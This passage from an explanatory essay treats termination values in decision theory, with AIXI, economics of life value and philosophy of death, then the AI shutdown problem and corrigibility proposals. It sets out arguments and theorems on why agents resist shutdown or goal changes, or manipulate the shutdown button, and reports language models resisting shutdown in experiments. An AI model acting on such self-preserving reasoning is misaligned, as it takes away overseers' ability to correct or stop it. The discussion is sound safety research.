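It could also go on for n periods and then stop, which is worth

(1 − γⁿ) · r / (1 − γ) + γⁿ · T

If the reward is constant, the value of continuing for some number of periods and then stopping is a weighted average of the value of continuing forever and the value of stopping now, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. When the reward varies, the agent has to look more than one period ahead. Suppose it would get −1 in this period and 5 in the next, its termination value is 0, and its discount factor is 0.9. Continuing for one period is worth −1, which is worse than stopping now, but continuing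 for two is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5.

The discount factor can represent the risk of not surviving as well as impatience. An agent that cares equally about every period, but has a 0.9 chance of surviving from each period to the next, also expects a total of r / (1 − 0.9) if its termination value is 0. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, derives the general result that mortality raises the rate at which a person discounts the future when their risk of death varies with age.

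### Adding a constant to every reward

Lowering the neutral point of wellbeing raised the value of saving a life, but it did not affect comparisons between options with the same number of years. Adding a constant to every reward works the same way.

Suppose an agent can exist for three periods with a reward of 5 in each, or for five periods with a reward of 2 in each, with no discounting and no reward afterwards. The totals are 15 and 10, so the agent prefers the shorter existence. Adding 4 to the reward in every period makes the totals 27 and 30, so it prefers the longer one.

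The change added 12 to the shorter life and 20 to the longer one. If both had lasted five periods, it would have added 20 to each, and the choice would have stayed the same. An agent deciding whether to stop can make the same mistake as the ice-cream chooser who left "neither" at 0. With a reward of 1 per period, a discount factor of 0.9 and a termination value of 0, the agent continues. If its designer lowers every reward by 2 but not the termination value, continuing is worth −10 and the agent stops. To preserve the original choice, the designer must also lower the termination value by 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

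### Death as missing probability

A designer can set a termination value without noticing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) identifies an implicit one in AIXI, the ideal agent behind the delusion-box examples.

AIXI considers every environment that a certain broad class of computer programs could generate. It gives simpler programs more weight and adjusts the weights as it observes more. Some of these programs stall at some point and never produce another observation. No general method can identify all of them in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. The missing amount, after a history h and an action a, is

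L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e given h and a)

where the sum covers every possible next observation e, including its reward.

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at that step. AIXI chooses each action based on a history that ends in an observation, so if no observation arrives, the agent never acts again.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, where it gets the same observation and reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided that the reward in this state is 0. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 of probability is missing. The expected reward for that step is 0.8. Assigning the missing 0.1 to a "dead" outcome with a reward of 0 makes the probabilities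 sum to 1 and leaves the expected reward at 0.8. The same holds at every later step, since the new terms are all 0.

So the agent behaves as if being dead were worth 0 per period, although nobody set that value and the agent need not represent death at all. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the value of death. If the designer subtracts 1 from both rewards in the example, they become 0 and −0.5 while death stays at 0, so death goes from being the worst of the three outcomes to being tied for best.

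Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that already knows how its environment works. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting choice to make.

- If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it has one. Death is still worth 0, and everything else is worth less.

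Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can therefore make a self-preserving agent seek its own end. The change would make no difference to an agent whose probabilities always sum to 1. A designer can avoid the problem by adding an explicit death state and deliberately choosing the reward for that state.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect might be useful as a tripwire. If designers gave a system negative rewards, it would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, and might do that instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this one would not depend on a stated condition that a clever system could get around. They call the idea tentative and acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would be dangerous unless it had a safe way to stop. An agent that wants to stop is also different from one that only lets others stop it.

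### How survival breeds confidence

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and Martin and colleagues show that its experience can only shift its beliefs towards safety. For any risky environment, they construct a safe twin by spreading the probability of death over the observations that could still occur. Both environments assign the same probabilities to what the agent will see if it survives. Only the agent's death would favour the risky one, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

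Suppose an agent initially thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death in each period. Each period the agent survives multiplies the odds that the environment is risky by 0.9.

| Periods survived | Probability that the environment is risky | Estimated risk of death in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

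If the environment really is risky, the true figure in the last column is 10 per cent throughout. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's belief in the risky environment, relative to the safe twin, can never rise. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it is following tends to zero, whatever the true risk. The second proof depends on how AIXI weights hypotheses, so it does not cover every agent of this type.

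A survivor that reasons this way is right to think it is probably safe. If 1,000 agents start in the position above, with half in each kind of environment, about 500 safe agents and three endangered ones will be left after 50 periods. But the three endangered agents take risks based on the same belief, and they will never learn from their own experience that they are wrong.

AIXI's confidence that it will survive does not extend to actions it has never tried. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. The agent always stays, and its experience would be the same if the jump were safe, so it learns nothing about whether it would survive jumping. It could become convinced that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving.

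### When missing probability means ignorance

AIXI normally maximises a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to utility functions on whole histories, including histories that end. A designer can then give each possible ending its own utility, instead of using the default value of 0 for missing probability.

The utility function must be continuous, meaning roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Otherwise the agent may have no best time to act. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent that first takes a certain action at step t receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t. It should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step always increases the reward.

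Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that missing probability has to mean death. A program that stalls may only have stopped making predictions, as a forecaster might make no forecast for next year without expecting the world to end. They know of no strong argument that the missing amount tends to match the chance of dying. In their alternative reading, the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every way of distributing it over the possible continuations and evaluates each policy by the distribution that is worst for that policy.

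If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, just as in the death state. They can differ when the lowest reward is not 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 0.5 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on.

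Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses the risky action has a 1/2 chance of getting the first reward, a 1/4 chance of getting the second and so on, so that policy is worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The agent chooses the safe policy. If we lower both rewards by 3, to −2 and −1, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one is worth −1 × 1/3 = −1/3. The agent now chooses the risky policy, because an early end spares it further losses.

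The table compares this with two other ways of treating the missing probability. In the second row, the agent has an explicit death state whose reward starts at 0 and falls by 3 along with the other rewards. In the third, the agent treats missing probability as ignorance and assumes it will get the lowest available reward from then on.

| What missing probability stands for | Original rewards: safe | Original rewards: risky | Lowered by 3: safe | Lowered by 3: risky |
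|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, always worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Death, lowered with the other rewards | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

Lowering the rewards changes the choice only in the first row. On the ignorance reading, every history goes on forever, so the constant adds the same amount to each. An agent using this reading prefers the risky action from the start, because it expects at worst a reward of 1 per step, which is all the safe action ever gives. Assuming that every history goes on forever would be disastrous if the missing probability meant death.

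The size of the termination value also matters. If the death state in this environment gives a reward of d per step, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + (2/3)d, so the agent takes the risk when d is above 0.5. Even if death gave 0, the agent would take the risk if action 2 gave a reward above 3. Martin and colleagues' theorem about self-preservation applies only when death is certain, so an agent with positive rewards may still risk death for a large enough reward.

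Neither reading is clearly right for every case. Wyeth and Hutter call their work exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead spread the missing probability over the remaining observations, which would make it as confident as the safe twin from the start.

### The constant that makes longer life good

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to value extra years of human life. Rosen considers a person with no heirs and no concern for others, whose utility depends on consumption if they survive and is a constant if they die. Like Jones, he sets the utility of death to 0, which doesn't affect any choice because only the difference between the utilities of life and death matters. Once the utility of death is fixed, the utility of being alive can no longer be set by convention.

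Hall and Jones needed this level in order to explain why Americans spend so much on health. The share of national spending that went to health care rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. In the simplest version of their 2007 model, which they set out in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, a person's lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year. With the degree of curvature they think most realistic, a year at consumption c has a utility of

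u(c) = b − 1/c

In a study of saving or investment, an economist could leave out the constant b because it cancels out. Here, leaving it out would give every year of life a negative value however rich the person was, so an early death would always be better than a late one. The table shows how b affects a choice between a long life and a shorter, richer one.

| b | 80 years at consumption 1 | 60 years at consumption 1.5 | Better life |
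|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −80 | −40 | The shorter |
| 1.5 | 40 | 50 | The shorter |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | Equal |
| 4 | 240 | 200 | The longer |

To set a realistic value for b, Hall and Jones use the amounts that people and governments pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one death on average. The lecture *How to value a person's life* explains that, for an expected-utility maximiser, a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing one's life is exactly 1/10,000 as bad as losing it. Hall and Jones choose b so that the life of an American in their late thirties is worth $3 million in the year 2000, which makes b 26 in their units. At $5 million, b is 42.7.

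Published estimates range from about $2 million to $9 million, so the constant is quite uncertain, and its value makes a large practical difference. At $5 million, the model implies that the United States should have spent 28 per cent of its national income on health in 2000, almost twice what it did spend. Under most sets of assumptions, the best share exceeds 30 per cent by 2050. As people get richer, extra years of life become a better purchase than extra goods, for the same reason that the society in *The A.I. Dilemma* grew less willing to risk extinction. With utility close to logarithmic, however, the best share falls slightly over time, because the returns to medical spending diminish faster than the returns to consumption.

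Rosen showed that a utility of life only slightly above zero has an odd consequence. He supposes that people pool their wealth and that survivors share what the dead leave behind. Take b = 1 and wealth of 1.5 per person. If everyone survives, each person consumes 1.5 and has a utility of 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. If each person has a 0.75 chance of surviving, survivors consume 2 and have a utility of 0.5, so the expected utility is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Expected utility is therefore higher under the more dangerous arrangement, although everyone in it prefers life to death. Rosen argues that for people without earnings the interesting cases are those where this does not happen. The result is a warning about the model, because a small error in b can make it imply that people would pay to avoid surviving when they would in fact pay to survive.

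The value a person puts on a longer life can also change while their preferences stay the same. In Rosen's model of a life with a known end, the amount someone would pay for a little extra time at the end grows at the rate of interest as they get older. At 3 per cent interest, an extension worth $1,000 to a person at 40 is worth about $3,300 to them at 80. Someone who takes a slow-acting risk when young may therefore regret it later. Rosen compares this with a gambler's regret after a loss, which may be painful but does not show that the original choice was irrational.

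### Total or average

Hall and Jones, like AIXI, add up utility over a life. An agent could instead care about its average utility per period. Suppose its rewards would be 10, 6 and 4 in three successive periods, it can stop after any of them, and stopping has a utility of 0.

| Stop after | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The first period | 10 | 10 |
| The second period | 16 | 8 |
| The third period | 20 | 6.67 |

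If the rewards in three periods are 10, 6 and 4, an agent that maximises its total reward continues to the end, and one that maximises its average reward stops after the first period. If we subtract 5 from each reward, the rewards become 5, 1 and −1. The running totals are now 5, 6 and 5, so the first agent stops after the second period. The averages all fall by 5, so the second agent still stops after the first.

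Averaging therefore avoids the problem of the missing zero, at least for an agent that has already begun. But it makes the decision to continue depend on a past that the agent can no longer change, which is hard to defend unless the agent cares about the shape of its life as a whole. For example, a period worth 6 counts against continuing only because an earlier one was worth 10. An agent whose rewards were −10, −6 and −4 would continue to the end, because each period after the first raises the average.

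Hall and Jones mention a version of their model that allows rules between the total and the average. It multiplies the utility of a year by life expectancy raised to a power, where a power of 1 gives the total and a power of 0 gives the average. With a power of 0.5 and the rewards of 10, 6 and 4, stopping after one, two or three periods scores 10, 11.3 and 11.5. The agent continues, but gains less by continuing than it would under the total.

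### Whether death can be bad

All these models give death a numerical value and compare it with the value of life. Epicurus, writing around 300 BC, thought people were wrong to fear death. He held that everything good or bad lies in sensation, and that death ends sensation. He concluded that death is neither good nor bad for us, since we no longer exist once it comes.

One way to express this is to give being dead a utility of 0. An agent whose future rewards are positive would still do better by continuing, so it would not be indifferent to when it stops. To get indifference, Epicurus would need the stronger claim that we cannot compare a longer life with a shorter one, because nobody is there to experience the missing years. The agent would then not rank the two lives or assign a number to being dead, so the continuation rule would not apply.

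Epicurus does not seem to have wanted this kind of indifference about living. He wrote that a wise person neither rejects life nor fears its absence, and picks the most pleasant time rather than the longest, as one picks the nicest food rather than the biggest helping. This resembles the agent that maximises its average pleasure, but it also fits one that maximises total pleasure, as long as the extra time would not be pleasant.

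The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected the Epicurean argument in his 1970 essay "Death", arguing that death is bad because of what it takes away, even though being dead is not unpleasant. He gave the example of an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man does not mind his condition, but most people think something terrible has happened to him, because he has lost the life he would otherwise have had. Under the continuation rule, the loss is the value of continuing minus the termination value, so it can be large even if the termination value is 0.

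The Roman poet Lucretius had raised a difficulty for views like Nagel's, which is that nobody mourns the time they missed before they were born. Nagel answered that a person could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, since anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. He suspected that this answer was too sophisticated to explain such a simple difference in attitude. A decision-maker does not need to settle the matter, because no option changes when the agent began.

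Nagel also held that experience itself has a positive value, apart from the good and bad things it contains, so life could be worth living even when the bad outweighed the good. This amounts to adding a constant to the utility of each conscious year, as Hall and Jones do. They inferred their constant from what people pay to avoid risks, while Nagel based his on reflection about what a life contains. He attached the value to experience, not bodily survival, so twenty years in a coma before death would add nothing. If Nagel is right, the neutral level for continuing to live is below the point at which pleasure and pain balance.

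### Desires that give a reason to go on

In a 1973 essay on immortality, Bernard Williams asked which desires could give someone a reason to live. Many desires assume that the person will be alive. Someone may want good food and freedom from toothache for as long as they live, but not see either as a reason to live longer. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, do give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to raise a child or finish a piece of work. He argued that someone who considers the future and decides to go on must have at least one categorical desire, because a desire that only applies if they are alive cannot help them decide whether to stay alive.

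His distinction helps explain why the missing zero is so hard to find. A utility function that represented only conditional desires would rank one year of life against another, and adding a constant to every year would not change the ranking. It would represent whether the keeper prefers the rock or the harbour light for the coming year, but not whether another year was better than none, because it would assign no value to termination, not even 0. Categorical desires supply the missing comparison because they apply both to futures in which the agent exists and to futures in which it does not.

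When AIXI's designers choose a range of rewards, they also set how the agent values continuing compared with stopping. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent acts as though it had an ongoing reason to continue, even if the designers only wanted to tell it which actions were better than others.

Williams thought that categorical desires would eventually run out. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She is 342, but an elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become bored and cold. She refuses to take the elixir again. Williams concluded that an endless life would become intolerable for anyone whose character stayed the same. If their character changed enough to prevent this, it would be unclear why they should care about the person they would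 become.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures, such as music and good company, can be repeated indefinitely if they are suitably spaced out. Whether he or Williams is right depends on how a person's rewards change over a very long time. If they stay above the level needed to justify continuing, a person following the rule never stops. If they fall below it permanently, a finite life is better, however slow the decline. On Williams's view, even someone whose categorical desires would eventually run out has a reason to avoid dying while they still have them.

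## When others can stop or change the agent

Other people may be able to stop an agent or change its goals. An expected-utility maximiser judges plans to do so, like everything else, by the outcomes it expects.

Suppose a lighthouse keeper cares only that the light burns at night, and he scores a year by the share of nights it does. A doctor offers him a tonic that would make him care only about fishing. He expects the light to burn on 70 per cent of nights if he refuses the tonic, but on only 10 per cent if he takes it, because he would usually be out in the boat. Refusing therefore scores 0.7 and accepting scores 0.1, so he refuses. The tonic would make him content, but his present utility function gives contentment no weight.

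Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In his example, an arsonist changes a book-loving agent's utility function so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would be pleased with the fires after the change, but beforehand it judges them by its current utility function and finds them terrible. It therefore has a reason to protect its utility function even if nobody gave it that goal.

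This reasoning has exceptions. The keeper should take the tonic if the doctor also sends an assistant who will keep the light burning on 90 per cent of nights, because that serves his present goal better than refusing. Omohundro adds that an agent may gain by acquiring a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, if its opponents find out and leave it alone.

### Three ways of valuing the future

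The keeper's refusal depends on both judging the future by his present utility function and correctly predicting how he would behave after taking the tonic. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues examined what happens when either condition is missing in artificial agents whose actions can rewrite their own utility functions.

A hedonistic agent, in their terms, scores each part of the future by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but calculates as though it would go on pursuing its present goals whatever happened to that function. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts that a changed agent will pursue the changed goals. If the tonic would give the keeper a utility function that assigns 1 to a year of fishing, the three kinds of agent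 value his options like this:

| Kind of agent | Refuse the tonic | Take the tonic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1 | Accept |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1 | Refuse |

The hedonistic agent accepts modification, and would do best with a utility function that gives everything the highest possible score. Its reasoning is also odd as decision theory, because it compares a 0.7 on one utility function with a 1 on another, even though the two functions have no common unit. For example, halving all the fisherman's utilities would make the hedonistic keeper refuse the tonic.

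The ignorant agent sees no harm in the tonic, so it would take it if paid a penny. It may also lose its goals by accident, since it has no reason to avoid an action that happens to rewrite them. Only the realistic agent reliably refuses the tonic. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

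"Harmless" here means harmless to the goals the agent already has. If its designers got those goals wrong and want to correct them, the realistic agent will object.

### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, describes the kind of agent designers would want instead. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

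*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) addresses the narrower task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Suppose the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions differ only in how likely they make a press. The table gives each action's expected utility for two agents. Both assign a utility of 10 to continuing, but one assigns 4 to shutdown and the other 12.

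| Action | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 4 | Shutdown worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

An agent that prefers to continue tries to prevent the button press, and one that prefers to stop tries to cause it. Leaving the button alone is a best action only if shutdown is worth exactly 10, and then all three actions are equally good.

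Thornley proves that the same thing happens to a wider class of agents, which need not have a utility function at all. The proof makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- It looks at least one step ahead, and values its present options by what it predicts it will then choose or receive.
- It is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
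- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not mind how probability is divided between them.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers one lottery to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

An agent that satisfies all six conditions will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, or to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

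The six conditions don't include completeness, so an agent could satisfy them all and have no preference about the button. Thornley uses a further theorem to show that an agent with complete preferences is rarely indifferent. Such an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short history or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in histories of the same length. This gives 36 pairs of a short history and a long one. The long histories all differ in value, so each short history can tie with at most one of them, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference and therefore a reason to interfere with the button.

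Designers also cannot rely on an agent leaving the shutdown button alone just because interfering requires a sacrifice. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and is indifferent between discovering nothing in a period and shutting down before it begins. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. Thornley proves that the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button.

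Designers could try to make the agent averse to interfering, which would violate the third assumption. If interfering carried a penalty of 5, the agent that assigns 4 to shutdown would leave the button alone, because preventing a press gains it only 2.4. But if continuing were worth 100 instead of 10, preventing a press would gain it 38.4 and the penalty would be too small. Thornley thinks an aversion can be at most part of the solution. Nobody can yet check whether a trained aversion is strong enough, or whether it extends to kinds of interference that didn't come up in training.

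### How much follows from the theorem

The theorem connects preferences about shutdown with actions, but it does not establish what a particular agent will prefer. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this leaves a large gap in the case that a dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. Thorstad considers agents that have been asked to stop and whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

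A request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad compares this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but if its owner tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it.

One reason for the change is that a shutdown request is evidence of danger. Suppose an agent's plan is worth 10 if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in disaster, and shutting down is worth 0. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, continuing has an expected utility of 8.9. If people are 25 times as likely to request a shutdown when disaster is coming, a request raises that chance to about 20 per cent and lowers the expected utility of continuing to about −12. The theorem still applies, but the agent now prefers that the shutdown button be pressed and will help to bring that about. Thorstad does not count this as a fault, since an agent heading for catastrophe should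 encourage people to stop it.

The agent may also care about complying for its own sake. It is then not indifferent between a history in which it obeys a request and one in which it resists the same request, so it violates Thornley's third assumption without any special training about buttons. Thorstad concludes that the argument for catastrophe needs a further premise, that agents will be badly confused about what people want or almost unconcerned about it. That premise is much stronger than Thornley's point that agents will not always do what we want.

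Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) try to show that most agents would prefer to keep running. They consider a patient agent in a situation that never came up in training. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice there, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to produces a function that doesn't. If training makes both functions equally likely, at most half of the functions an agent might learn favour shutdown, and the share falls as the number of such states grows. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one.

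Experiments on language models partly support both sides. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers asked the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The study is weak evidence about what models would do if a catastrophe were at stake, because nothing serious depended on the maths problems.

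Thornley wants a safeguard for cases where attempts to give an agent good goals have failed. If an agent cares about people's requests, those attempts have partly succeeded, so Thorstad's reply does not remove the need for the safeguard. The reply does count against using the theorem alone to argue that catastrophe is likely, because partial success might be enough to prevent it.

### A correction term that equalises the two results

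The agents in the table interfere because continuing and shutting down have different utilities. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correction that makes them equal, and Soares and colleagues studied a version of it. Let N be the utility function for the agent's normal work and S its utility function for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is N. If somebody does, it is S + θ, where

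θ(A) = E[N given A and no press] − E[S given A and a press]

E stands for the expected value, and A is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone will press the button. If p is the probability of a press, the expected utility of A is

(1 − p) · E[N given A and no press] + p · (E[S given A and a press] + θ(A)) = E[N given A and no press]

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's expected utility. For the agent that assigned 10 to continuing and 4 to shutdown, θ is the difference, 6, and all three actions are worth 10. The agent accepts shutdown and continuation equally, and will not give up any utility to make either more likely.

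But the agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Repairing a broken button would take time from its normal work and gain it nothing, so it leaves the button broken, which violates one of the conditions for being corrigible. Even if a shutdown tonight is almost certain, the agent has no reason to arrange for somebody else to tend the lamp.

The correction can give the agent a new reason to cause a press. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, and N will be 10 in good weather and 2 in bad. If a press is unrelated to the weather, the expected value of N given no press is 6. If the agent can arrange for somebody to press the button whenever the weather is bad, no press means good weather, and the expected value rises to 10. The correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent prefers this arrangement even though it doesn't improve the weather.

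An agent with this correction violates the theorem's first assumption. The correction depends on what the agent could achieve by continuing, so the agent's ranking of a particular shutdown against a particular continuation changes with its other options. Thornley sees some promise in this approach but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable.

### Uncertainty about the true utility

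Another approach gives the agent the goal of maximising a person's utility without telling it what that utility is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot with this goal. The robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who may approve the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected utility of

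0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

If she knows which it is, she will approve the good plan and stop the bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot defers, and it accepts being switched off because she would switch it off only if the plan were bad. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the robot benefits from what she knows about the plan, just as the keeper would benefit from hearing a reliable weather forecast before choosing.

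The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the plan is good. If the robot gives the plan a probability q of being good, acting is worth 10q − 8(1 − q) and deferring is worth 10q, so deferring is better by 8(1 − q). This difference is 4 when q is 0.5, 0.08 when q is 0.99, and 0 when q is 1.

People also make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, deferring at even odds is worth 5 − 9e, and the robot should act on its own once e exceeds 4/9. The more confident the robot is in its plan, the lower the human's error rate must be for deferring to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the robot stops deferring when it is more than about 88 per cent sure that its plan is good.

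Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove similar results for a robot that learns a person's utilities from her choices. If she never errs, deferring to her is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is never best. If she sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on the numbers. When consulting her carries a utility penalty, a robot that is already certain of her utilities does better not to ask, even if she never errs.

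Benavoli and colleagues also identify a problem with training language models, which usually requires a human judge to prefer one of two answers. A judge who cannot rank the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can compare any two answers will mistake this for error, which gives it a reason to trust its own judgement over hers. The researchers recommend letting judges report that they cannot compare the answers.

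Under this approach the agent accepts correction only to the extent that it expects to learn from it. An agent that is confident and wrong may have no reason to defer. The agent can also stop deferring if it and the human disagree about the facts, since she may switch off a plan that the agent believes would serve her goals. Benavoli and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

### Shutdown as the final goal

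In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take the opposite approach and propose giving an agent the single final goal of shutting down. Its utility could be 1 if it shuts down and 0 otherwise. Its designers control shutdown and allow it only after the agent has done something useful, so the agent does the work in order to be shut down.

Such an agent accepts every request to stop. It also has little use for money or influence, which help with most goals but hardly with this one. If it became powerful enough to escape its designers' control, it would probably use that power to switch itself off. Martin and colleagues had hoped negative rewards would provide a similar tripwire.

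By Thornley's theorem, though, the agent will try to get the button pressed. It does useful work only while that is the most reliable way to do so. Suppose finishing its task would lead to shutdown with probability 0.9, and alarming its designers would do so with probability 0.95. The agent prefers to alarm them, and its utility function gives no weight to any damage it does in the process. Goldstein and Robinson recognise this danger. The designers would have to make sure that harmful behaviour never offered a better chance of shutdown than useful work.

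The goal also needs a careful definition. An agent whose utility depends on staying off has a reason to care whether someone might turn it back on, and therefore a reason to influence what happens after it shuts down.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

The ties in the fact-finding example were rare because the agent's preferences were complete. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. An offer of enough money might close Jane's gap between singing and being an astronaut, but no improvement, however large, would make such an agent prefer a long history to a short one, or the reverse.

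Thornley defines a lack of preference by behaviour: the agent chooses at random. This need not mean that the agent would resist shutdown half the time, because outside a simple test it can never choose for certain how long it will run. Resisting may leave a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, and allowing shutdown a 99 per cent chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. A competent agent should not give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

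The agent's options are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths. Thornley adds the assumption that an agent with no preference among several prizes won't give anything up to change their chances. For example, if a wheel decides which free ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller to make pistachio more likely. So if one option is at least as good as another at every possible length, and better at one or more, the agent chooses it whatever the probabilities of the lengths are.

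In Thornley's example, an agent's designers have failed to give it good goals, and it cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip in the first period.

| | Lasts one period | Lasts two periods | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

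An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. The agent with Thornley's preferences allows it, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2. The main attraction of the proposal is that the agent accepts an early end even though nobody wanted it to have the goal it has.

The comparison works because resisting uses resources that could have gone into paperclips. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but gives some exceptions. For example, the agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It would not be trying to stay on, so the remedy is to have more than one way to shut it down.

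The case is harder if the agent would take successful resistance as a sign of its own power. Suppose it expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and lasts two periods. Allowing shutdown is still better if the agent lasts one period, by 1 to 0, but resisting is now better if it lasts two, by 10 to 3. Comparing the options at each length no longer determines which one the agent chooses.

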